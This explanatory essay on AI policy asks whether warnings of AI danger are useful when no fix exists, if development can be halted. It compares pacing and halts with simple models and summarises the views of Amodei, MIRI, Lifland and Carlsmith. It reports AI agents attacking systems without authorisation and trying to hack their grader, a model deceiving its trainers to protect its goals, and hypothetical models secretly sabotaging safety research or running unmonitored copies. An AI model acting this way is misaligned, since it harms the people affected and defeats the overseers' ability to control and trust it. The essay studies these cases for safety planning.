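# Whether warning time before an AI catastrophe is useful without a fix if development can be halted

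## What is the dispute about warnings and fixes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build general-purpose models that grow more capable with each generation. Many researchers, and the heads of some of these companies, believe that a later model could cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping its developers' control or by helping someone make a biological weapon. If capabilities grow gradually, weaker models may show the same faults earlier and on a smaller scale, which would give people some warning. The dispute is about how useful that warning is when nobody knows how to fix the fault. Some people think it is of little use, because the danger will arrive before a fix does. Others think that people who see a danger coming can stop building the systems that pose it, even without a fix.

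An incident in 2026 shows what such a warning can look like. A swarm of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) at the developer OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own internal testing. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, gave it as one of two reasons for slowing the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet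 with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### Warnings, fixes and halts

A *warning shot* is an event that publicly shows a danger while doing much less harm than the catastrophe it warns of. The OpenAI incident fits that description. Warnings can also be less public, as when a model deceives its testers in a laboratory.

How much a warning helps depends on three lengths of time. *Warning time* runs from the first usable sign of a danger to the catastrophe, if development continues at its normal speed. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is for one kind of disaster. *Time to fix* is how long researchers need to find a solution that makes the dangerous systems safe enough to build and use. For most of these dangers, that means progress in *alignment*, the work of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, even when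 nobody is watching it. *Time to halt* runs from the warning until a stop or slowdown takes effect, including the weeks or years people spend arguing over what the warning meant and agreeing on what to do.

A *halt* is a stop, temporary or indefinite, to the training, internal use or release of AI systems above some level of capability. It need not affect the AI that people already use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across the board.) A *pause* is a halt intended to end at a set date or when some condition is met. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who has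 done most to popularise the word, says that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

### Where a developer can hold a system back

The word "stop" is ambiguous unless one specifies which activity has to stop. Building a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, starts with *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Stopping before pre-training prevents the more capable model from existing. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks, and much of its skill at long, independent work comes from this stage. A company that stops between the two stages has a model with a great deal of knowledge but less practice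 in acting on it.

The developer can then use the model for its own work, including AI research, whether or not the public ever sees it. This is called *internal deployment*. *Release* gives outsiders access. Most leading companies release a model by running it on servers they control, so they can withdraw it later. Others publish *open weights*, the model's own files, which anyone can copy and run and which can't be recalled once published.

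Withholding a model from release still leaves much of the danger in place. OpenAI's swarm came out of internal testing, so keeping the model from customers would not have prevented the attack. A company can also use an unreleased model to develop its successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Some proposals therefore restrict internal use. One is a *waiting period*, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei has suggested a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government power to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes these proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He supports the blocking power but expects bitter arguments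 over how officials would use it, and he would make the waiting period longer.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acted on its own at two of these points, delaying one model's pre-training by at least six weeks and promising a 14-day waiting period.

### Why a warning might run out

The case against relying on warnings starts from a premise that many optimists share, that progress is gradual. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this the approximate continuity assumption. Under it, capabilities will not make large jumps if computing power and research effort grow without jumps. The paper concludes that developers can safely put off work on some risks because people will foresee them in time to develop countermeasures, provided that safety research speeds up in parallel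 with everything else.

Safeguards can fall behind AI capability even when progress is gradual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows this with a simple model. Let C_AI(t) be the capability of AI at time t and C_control(t) people's capacity to control it, both measured on one fixed scale. The gap between them, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, however smooth both curves are. However, a widening gap can still be small, and the model does not specify how large a gap would be dangerous.

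Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in an online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), that noticing a problem is different from solving it. They compare AI with Apollo 1, the American spacecraft whose crew died in a cabin fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component. They traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and worked out how the pure-oxygen atmosphere had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon did so. When an AI model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. They argue that NASA could learn from its disaster because its rocket already almost worked, and that AI companies are nowhere near that position.

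Some faults have indeed persisted despite a great deal of attention. Researchers have known for more than a decade about adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a model err, and still have no general cure. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few months is a short time and the developers had reduced the behaviour. But it does show that a known fault remained in products that people kept using.

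Amodei draws a more hopeful lesson from similar material. When campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them, he thought, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong. He thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI do much of the safety research.

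Given these figures, a warning time of 6 to 12 months may run out before the problem is solved. Faster progress makes this more likely. The Google DeepMind researchers concede that recursive self-improvement could produce new capabilities before anyone can devise countermeasures. They propose using AI to accelerate safety research too, but say it is hard to predict whether AI will help safety research as much as it helps capabilities in the long run.

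### Stopping without a fix

This conclusion depends on an unstated assumption in the steps above, that development continues after the warning. If development can be halted, a warning has a second use, which is to persuade people to stop. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a member of the AI evaluation group METR, has the subtitle "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." Someone who learns that a bridge is unsafe can close it without knowing how to repair it. Similarly, a developer could leave a dangerous model untrained, or lock it away unused, while the science catches up.

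According to this reply, development has to be halted within the warning time, but the fix can come later if the halt lasts until then (the arithmetic is in "When does a halt make up for a missing fix?"). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates a halt, describes such a sequence in the *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance. In this sequence, a disaster that governments recognise as a warning shot leads to a short pause. Governments use the pause to arrange a lasting moratorium, which gives researchers time to understand AI well enough to solve the safety problems. MIRI adds that the legal and technical machinery for stopping could take years to build, which is a reason to begin before any warning shot.

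Others think the time for a halt is already short. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimates that, without a slowdown, the median arrival date for superintelligence is perhaps early 2028. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, then in a substantial share of cases only a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months would avoid catastrophe.

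The reply is that competition will lead developers to use the system anyway. A company that stops alone takes on all the disadvantages of stopping but removes only its own share of the danger, and its rivals may use the time to overtake it. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so even a delay of weeks matters to them. Likewise, an American halt that China did not join might change who builds a dangerous system without preventing it from being built. Even if every developer believed the warning, each might still use a flawed model because it expected the others to do so.

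The objection is to stopping alone, and several of those who make it therefore want a joint stop or slowdown. Experts told Fortune after the OpenAI incident that no single company could credibly slow down by itself, and that the companies wanted a government-backed arrangement to verify any slowdown and bind all of them at once. Anthropic has named much the same conditions for a pause, according to Scientific American. It thinks the leading developers would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

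### Who holds which position

MIRI holds that only a global halt to frontier AI development would be sufficient, because smarter-than-human AI is imminent and the science of making it safe is immature. It says humanity might choose not to wait for a warning shot before pausing, since one is not guaranteed to come before a calamity. Where a halt is not yet politically possible, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects and verify that none remain. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would give no warning shots, so any warning shot would come from a much weaker system, and people might well draw the wrong lesson from it.

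The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland writes that if talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race anyway, American developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing. Unlike MIRI's halt, the group's preferred deal, Plan A, would let training restart under joint rules once negotiators have agreed on them. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group fears that a complete stop would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

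**Amodei favors slowing AI development but not stopping it.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. His position depends on that last belief, since he adds of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

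Some people expect to find most faults through testing and everyday use, and to fix them as they appear. The Google DeepMind researchers defend a careful version of this view, in which developers work now on the risks they can already foresee and defer the rest until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. They argue that countermeasures are much easier to design once people know how a capability arises, and that some worries may turn out to be unfounded.

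## When does a halt make up for a missing fix?

A toy model illustrates how strict and how long a halt would have to be to make up for a missing fix. Its starting figures are assumptions close to numbers that people in the dispute have given, and nobody has measured any of them.

### How much slowing is enough

Call the warning time W, the time to fix F and the time to halt H, all in months from the first usable sign of danger. Suppose that once a measure takes effect, capabilities grow k times more slowly than before, so that with k = 2 a year's ordinary progress takes two years. Development runs at full speed for the first H months, which uses up H months of the warning. What remains before the catastrophe is W − H months' worth of ordinary progress, and at the slower pace that takes k(W − H) months. Researchers therefore have this many months in all:

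H + k(W − H)

Setting the total equal to F and solving for k gives the slowdown they need:

k = (F − H)/(W − H)

Let W be 12 months, the upper end of Amodei's estimate for a destructive swarm of agents. Let F be 60 months, a fairly modest reading of Lifland's view that safety needs many years of slowdown.

| Time to halt (H) | Warning time left | Slowdown needed (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 5 |
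| 3 months | 9 months | 6.3 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 |
| 9 months | 3 months | 17 |
| 11 months | 1 month | 49 |
| 12 months or more | none | no slowdown is enough |

Delay raises the required slowdown a little at first and then steeply. Three months spent arguing raise it from a factor of 5 to about 6, another six months raise it to 17, and after a year it is too late to slow down. Overestimating the warning time has a similar effect. If W is really 6 months, the lower end of Amodei's range, a measure that takes effect after three months has to slow progress by a factor of 19 instead of about 6.

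Companies have tried nothing close to even a sixfold slowdown. Lifland reports modelling in which Anthropic's voluntary measures delay the most dangerous capabilities by a few weeks at most ("What did the AI pauses of 2026 achieve?").

Some critics think slowing down is the wrong remedy. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) pictures a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first compared Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h, but when Anthropic promised a 14-day waiting period, he decided that 85 was more accurate. Those speeds correspond to a k of 1.8 and 1.06. He advises stopping the car, and the model supports him on one point. The fog means that nobody knows W, and without W nobody can work out how much slowing is enough, whereas a full stop works for any W longer than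 H. But the metaphor leaves out what the driver has to do after stopping, because alignment problems, unlike fog, don't clear up by themselves.

### How long a full stop has to last

Suppose that capabilities stand completely still for D months. Let r be the speed of safety research during the halt, compared with its normal speed, so that r = 0.5 means researchers make half their usual progress. Outside the halt, development runs for W months in total before the catastrophe, some of them before the halt and the rest after it, and research proceeds normally in those months. The halt adds rD months' worth of work. For the total to reach F, the halt has to last at least

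D = (F − W)/r

With the same figures as before, the halt must last 48 months if research keeps its normal pace and 96 months if it runs at half speed. The figure falls to 24 months if research runs at double speed (r = 2), which might happen if companies moved many of their staff and computers from capabilities to safety. The formula no longer includes H, so starting the halt earlier doesn't make it shorter, but it still has to start before month 12.

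This is the riskiest acceptable schedule, because development restarts with the fix unfinished and researchers complete it just as the warning time expires. A more careful government would want the fix finished before it let anyone resume, so it would need a halt of (F − H)/r months. For H = 3, that is 57 months at full research speed and 114 at half speed.

The extra months protect against *compute overhang*, the unused computing power and know-how that build up during a halt and could make progress faster when it ends. The effect might be large under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, *AI 2040*, 2026). Software progress mostly stops under their deal, but companies go on building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what would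 happen if the deal broke down. Computing power would have grown about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster, so a burst that would once have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

If development ran 25 times faster after a halt, nine months of unused warning time would shrink to about eleven days. These figures are extrapolations for a plan that deliberately lets computers accumulate, partly because its designers think extra computing power makes safer methods practical. A halt that also stopped the building of chips and data centres would leave less computing power to speed up development afterwards. Even then, developers could not count on still having the rest of the warning time after a long halt.

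The halt also has to last until the research is finished. If it has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of lasting four years and a 43% chance of lasting eight. So if four years' research runs at half speed, the chance of finishing it falls from 66% to 43%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports that one member of the Plan A team puts the chance of an international slowdown breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years at about 50%. Spread evenly, that is roughly 7% a year, which gives a 76% chance of lasting four years and a 57% chance of lasting eight. ("Could rival companies and countries be held to a halt?" covers the causes of collapse.) If the halt collapses early, researchers keep what they have learned, so two years at full speed would still have supplied half of the missing 48 months.

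### What researchers could do with the extra time

Much of the disagreement about halting is really a disagreement about r. Can safety research advance while capabilities stand still?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt. Amodei writes that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" In his view the models of that time were too weak to teach alignment researchers much. If alignment research during the halt had moved at a tenth of its ordinary rate, six months would have produced about 18 days' worth of ordinary progress.

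He calls current models, by contrast, an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. In the OpenAI swarm, for example, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and investigators could study what they had done. In 2023 people could only speculate about behaviour like that.

This is a good argument about alignment research, but people can also use a pause to prepare for a later halt. They can write its rules, develop ways to verify compliance and practise using both. MIRI says this preparation takes years. Starting it in 2023 would have taught researchers nothing about deceptive models, but it might have shortened the time needed to halt once such models arrived. The table shows how much a faster halt can help.

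Amodei's belief that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk implies a gap between F and W of perhaps 12 to 24 months, with r near 1. Lifland's gap is several times larger. Both think researchers could make good use of the time, but they disagree about how much work is left. Neither has a measurement to support his estimate. The model is also crude here because it treats safety as a threshold that researchers reach at F, when the danger may shrink a little with each year of work.

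If researchers learn more from more capable models, there is a reason to halt late. Suppose that a halt in month 3 would leave them with models too weak to be very informative, so that r is 0.5, while a halt in month 9 would allow research at full speed. A government that waits for the fix before restarting would then have to halt for 114 months in the first case and 51 in the second. Waiting six more months to halt therefore shortens the halt by more than five years, but it leaves a margin of only three months. If the true warning time turns out to be eight months instead of twelve, the catastrophe will come before the planned halt.

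In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, describes a "sweet spot" where AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have in place. He considers this range a natural focus for efforts to restrain AI development, but he isn't sure that it exists in practice or that developers could stay in it for long.

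The Plan A team puts great weight on AI doing the research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that a sufficient science of alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and that enough fast and clever AI agents might develop one much sooner. If so, r could be far above 1, and a halt at too low a level of capability would lose that advantage. The post gives the example of a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when safety researchers would have studied systems that nobody went on to build.

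Its author would accept a shorter slowdown in exchange for better work, since five years at r = 2 yields 120 months' worth of research, while ten years at r = 0.5 yields 60. A slowdown could also let companies accept what the author calls a safety tax, a loss of efficiency in return for a safer design. For instance, they could keep using models that write out their reasoning in words, which people can monitor, and make up the lost performance with extra computing power. That would shorten F, because these systems would be easier to make safe.

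The author estimates a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude one that caps computing power with no exemption for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one planner's guesses, but the planner has worked through the details and expects a larger gain from running a slowdown well rather than crudely (45 percentage points) than from having a crude slowdown rather than none (30 points).

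Sceptics of this approach doubt that the sweet spot exists for the work that matters most. They argue that an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust with them. An untrustworthy assistant might produce a great deal of research that looked sound but wasn't, in which case the true r would be much lower than anybody thought. Researchers could easily check some kinds of work, such as experiments that others can repeat. Conceptual arguments about how a much more capable system will behave are harder to check, and the decision to end a halt may depend on them.

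### The objection that safety comes from use

Some opponents of a pause put r close to zero. They say aviation became safe because aircraft flew, some crashed, and investigators found out what had failed. Theory and laboratory tests were not enough. On this view, an AI accident is valuable mainly as a detailed record of a real failure that engineers can reproduce and study, and less for the alarm it causes. A halt would cut off these records, so a pause until AI is safe would never end. They would rather continue development, find faults while they are small and fix them as they appear.

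One reply is that people would go on using existing models during a halt on frontier development, and researchers could go on learning from those models' failures. The long history of adversarial examples suggests that researchers already have more failures than they can explain, so a halt would set them back very little in studying faults of that kind.

Aviation is also an awkward example for opponents of halting, because when crashes suggest that every aircraft of one type shares a defect, the authorities ground that type until they understand the cause. Learning from accidents works in aviation because even the worst air crash leaves people able to investigate it, whereas a halt is meant for failures so large that they might leave nobody to do so.

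The objection still holds for faults that appear only in more capable models. Researchers who study the same frozen systems year after year will learn most of what they can from them, and r will fall. Suppose r starts at 1 and halves every two years. Even an endless halt then yields only about 35 months' worth of research (24 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), which is less than the missing 48 months. If r halves every four years instead, researchers make up the 48 months after about 82 months. So a complete freeze can fail to produce a fix however long it lasts, even when the research goes well at the start.

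### Carlsmith's account of capability restraint

One way out of that difficulty is to advance capabilities in steps, each of which waits for the safety work to catch up. The fullest version of this idea is in Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, which names three abilities a civilisation needs to handle the alignment problem. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

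A halt is one form of restraint, and it depends on the other two abilities, risk evaluation and safety progress. People need to evaluate risk to know when to begin or end a halt, and they need to make progress on safety during it for anything to improve.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it, and that developers fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Unless opponents of restraint deny that there are any realistic scenarios in which uncontrolled AI would kill or disempower humanity, he argues, their plan for the scenarios that require restraint amounts to dying. He therefore wants people to start "building the brakes", so that they can stop if stronger evidence of danger appears. Someone who thinks a halt is probably unnecessary can still support having that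 option.

He calls stopping dangerous work "red-lighting" and approving work that has become safe enough "green-lighting". Many proposals for a halt cover only red-lighting, and he thinks they miss some of the hardest questions. A workable system has to allow alignment research on real AI systems and set the standard a developer must meet before continuing. Within one country, this could work much like aviation regulation. A company would submit its case that the next step is safe, and a regulator that builds no AI itself would approve or reject it. This is much harder between rival countries, because inspectors would see each side's most valuable secrets.

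Carlsmith would have the restraints apply again at each new level of capability. He warns against imagining one long pause in which researchers solve alignment, followed by a return to the old race. In the toy model, his approach means a series of shorter halts, with new informative models after each one, so that r recovers before it falls too far. But each increase in capability uses some of the remaining warning time, and somebody has to judge correctly that it is safe.

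He thinks a large coalition of countries could, by controlling computing power, be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years and perhaps much longer. He doubts it could do so for decades, mainly because research into better algorithms is hard to police. If he is right, the 48-month halt is achievable and the 96-month one is doubtful. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research anyway, since researchers would make the easiest gains then.

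Carlsmith also disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to abandon technical work and promote a ban instead. The model gives his view some support, because safety work and restraint multiply each other, so every increase in r shortens the halt that governments have to sustain. His support for any particular halt is also conditional, since he accepts that its drawbacks can come to outweigh its benefits even while a serious risk of misalignment remains ("What does a halt cost?").

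### When a halt replaces the fix

All of this assumes that a fix exists and that researchers will find it. If they never do, F is infinite, and slowing progress by any finite factor or halting it until a fixed date only postpones the catastrophe. The sixfold slowdown in the example moves the catastrophe from month 12 to month 60, which still benefits anyone alive in the meantime. Preventing it altogether requires an indefinite halt.

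A halt meant to buy time for a fix needs a research programme, access to informative models and a standard for restarting. If people have given up on a fix, the halt doesn't need any of these, but it has to last. With a 10% risk of collapse each year, it has about a 4% chance of lasting 30 years. For even odds of lasting 50 years, the annual risk would have to be below about 1.4%.

Carlsmith distinguishes solving the alignment problem from avoiding it, which means not building superintelligent agents at all. He counts a global pause as avoidance and thinks it works best as a step towards a solution. A permanent ban would need permanent, intrusive enforcement, which would be hard to sustain and possibly dangerous, and humanity would lose any benefits that only superintelligence can bring. He thinks a decision never to build it would be a serious mistake, and one that people couldn't keep to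 anyway. Still, he concedes that a stop with no plan for restarting may be worth having if further progress is dangerous enough, because it is simpler to design and people could work out the rest once the situation was stable.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve alignment, and would use a halt to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could try. Carlsmith expects any biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, the enhanced people would have to grow up or undergo treatment, and they would then have to do the research. If a halt had a 10% risk of collapse each year, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Another option is to copy the working structure of human brains into computers, so that human-like researchers could work faster and in larger numbers. Carlsmith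 thinks this is still a long way off, though AI could speed it up.

Nobody will know at the start which kind of halt it is, because nobody knows F. That makes the standard for restarting very important. A commentator writing for the National University of Singapore complained that Anthropic had called for a slowdown without giving any exit criteria, and asked what alignment research would have to achieve before development could safely resume. Without such criteria, a halt may end when people lose patience. If the criteria are impossibly strict, the pause would become a permanent ban that nobody had decided on. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, persist during a pause. He would have governments keep asking whether another year of waiting still reduces the overall danger.

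Amodei accepts in principle the case for halting in place of a fix, since he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He hasn't said what evidence would persuade him. After three years without a fix, it would be hard to tell whether one is two years away or doesn't exist.

### How often would a warning make the difference?

Critics often argue that campaigns for a pause matter only if alignment is hard and warnings are effective. If alignment is easy, developers will fix the problem in time anyway, and if warnings are ineffective, nobody will stop. The critics add that public warnings might be rarest when a halt is most needed, because a badly misaligned model would gain little by attacking people openly while it was still weak. It would do better to sabotage safety research or run unmonitored copies of itself inside the company that built it.

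Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and, if it is, a 30% chance of a warning that leads to a halt in time. If the halt needs to last four years and has a 66% chance of doing so, the overall chance that it succeeds is about 10%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound within its limits, and an individual campaigner could fairly ask whether other work would do more good. It is a weak reason for a government to go without the means to halt development, because a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe on this scale would justify a great deal of effort.

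In this model, the first condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a halt is useful whenever F is longer than W. With a year's warning, that includes any problem that takes 13 months or more to fix. Amodei is optimistic about alignment, but given his extra year or two, slowing down still matters on his view. The same reasoning would apply to problems other than misalignment, such as an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon when developers had no reliable safeguard against it.

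Effectiveness means that H is shorter than W. A spectacular accident can bring that about, but so can a laboratory result if the people who see it have the authority to act. A company that catches its model trying to start an unmonitored copy has a usable warning, even if the public never hears of it. Covert sabotage is harder to catch, and the critics have a strong point there, because a sign that nobody notices gives no warning time.

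Their argument is more a case against waiting for a warning than against halting. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, and MIRI says humanity needn't wait for a warning shot that may never come. Someone who expects alignment to be hard and warnings to be rare has more reason to agree with them than someone who expects clear signs of danger.

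## Do warnings make people stop when there is no fix?

In the toy model, the time to halt is a number of months. In practice, people have to notice a sign of danger, agree on what it means and decide to stop, and they can fail at any of these steps. Some of the firmest advocates of a halt expect them to fail.

### The argument from COVID-19

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, takes his evidence from the pandemic and *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it deadlier or more contagious, often to learn how dangerous strains might arise. In early 2021, he advised people worried about AI to practice by doing everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risk. He told them that if the world couldn't agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, it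 wouldn't agree on AI research either.

In Soares's judgement, campaigners against the riskiest biology research had achieved approximately nothing by 2022. That research should have been easier to stop than AI development. Governments often fund the laboratories, so they could stop paying. According to Soares, only a handful of scientists are keen on the riskiest work, and no industry depends on it. AI companies have enormous commercial reasons to continue, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract than a disease everyone has just lived through.

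Soares considers two replies. One is that governments may not have to do anything very large or precise for AI to go well, and he admits that he doesn't really understand this view. The other is that officials listen to senior advisers, and that the people worried about pandemics were still too junior in 2021. He has some sympathy with this second reply, but he thinks anyone who expects governments to respond well to the next warning has to explain why sensible advisers will have more influence then.

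Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the example in *Will there be warning shots?* Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to ban the most dangerous experiments. They say the research was continuing around the world "largely unfettered" in August 2025, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. President Trump had ordered agencies that May to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy. That order came five years after the pandemic began and applied only to US funding.

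Readers of the 2022 post objected that governments have sometimes acted forcefully on a threat, citing the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the work to fix the Y2K computer bug, the Nunn–Lugar programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. None of the examples required anyone to give up a profitable activity, which also makes them weak evidence about halting AI development.

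Soares's comparison has a weakness too. Nobody has established that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic, so governments never had to respond to a disaster they knew the research had caused. They might respond differently to an accident that investigators could trace to a particular AI model.

### Why people may not recognise a warning

However, tracing an accident to AI could be difficult. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines a misaligned AI system that controls intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. Reporters write about ageing medical technology, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some of those still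 following the story don't believe it. The next time something similar happens, people worry less because they think they have heard it before.

Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, argues that a warning moves only people who are already prepared to understand it. They have to know in advance what would confirm the danger and recognise it quickly when it happens, and the warning has to point to something they can do next. She had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation. When ChatGPT did so, she left her job in another field and was running a campaign within months. Her example supports her claim about preparation, but many investors read the same event differently and responded by putting far more money into AI.

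A comment under Elmore's post quotes a related argument by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, who holds that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was writing about Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. By definition a warning shot does little harm, so anyone who wants to dismiss it can say that nothing bad happened. A weak model's early attempts at deception will also look clumsy and even endearing, like a small child's threat to kill someone. Developers patch the behaviour, users joke about it, and everybody gets used to it. Accident investigators call this the normalisation of deviance. People conclude that a fault is safe to ignore because it did no damage, until several such faults coincide.

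Sceptics who say they will take a danger seriously after a warning shot are saying only that they will believe in it once something convinces them. It would help to write down beforehand which observation would be convincing, though Elmore's account of one experiment suggests that a loose agreement isn't enough. Before ChatGPT, she writes, people in AI safety all agreed that they would want to shut everything down if a model deceived its trainers to protect its goals. When researchers found something like this in an Anthropic model, experts argued about whether it was really the red line they had imagined. An advance agreement would have to define the observation exactly and specify who would then stop doing what.

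Some advocates of an immediate halt have listed eight conditions for a successful warning. The warning event has to be likely, early enough to allow a response, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody has to have a workable policy ready.

They doubt that the disasters people usually discuss would meet all eight. A pandemic started with AI's help would be shocking, but scientists have never settled where the 1918 influenza came from, and they haven't shown how to tell whether a chatbot helped design a virus. Companies could also argue that the world needed better AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack would be easier to attribute. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They did no physical damage, but the attack caused shortages that drew in the White House. A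 2015 attack cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians but made little lasting impression outside the security world, perhaps because the power came back within hours. After any cyberattack, the obvious response is to buy more AI for defence.

The eight conditions for changing the public's mind seem hard to meet together. If a warning had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. But a handful of scientists or officials can sometimes order a stop after a warning that falls well short of them, as has happened several times in biology.

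Ordinary people might not need a disaster to take the danger seriously either. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that disasters such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the attacks of 11 September are a bad comparison, because politicians could mostly wait for one before acting without endangering themselves, whereas an uncontrolled AI would threaten them personally. The post compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. This is a good reason to think that leaders can take an unseen danger seriously, but a much weaker reason to expect them to stop, since the governments that first understood the bomb raced to build it. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but neither disarmed.

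### Preparing the response

If people are likely to misread a warning, campaigners can try to decide in advance what should follow from it. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an exploratory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people are doing this work and that it could matter a great deal. Governments find it hard to justify rules against a danger nobody has seen, but after a visible failure, campaigners can ask them to respond to something that has happened. Modest preparation could determine whether that response is good or bad, and people who have committed to a plan beforehand are less prone to panic and wishful thinking afterwards.

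The post also mentions that Amodei once said he would support much stronger regulation if he saw stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In 2026 he saw such evidence and called for a slowdown ("What did the AI pauses of 2026 achieve?"). He had not said in any detail what that evidence would be, but he had at least said publicly that his position could change.

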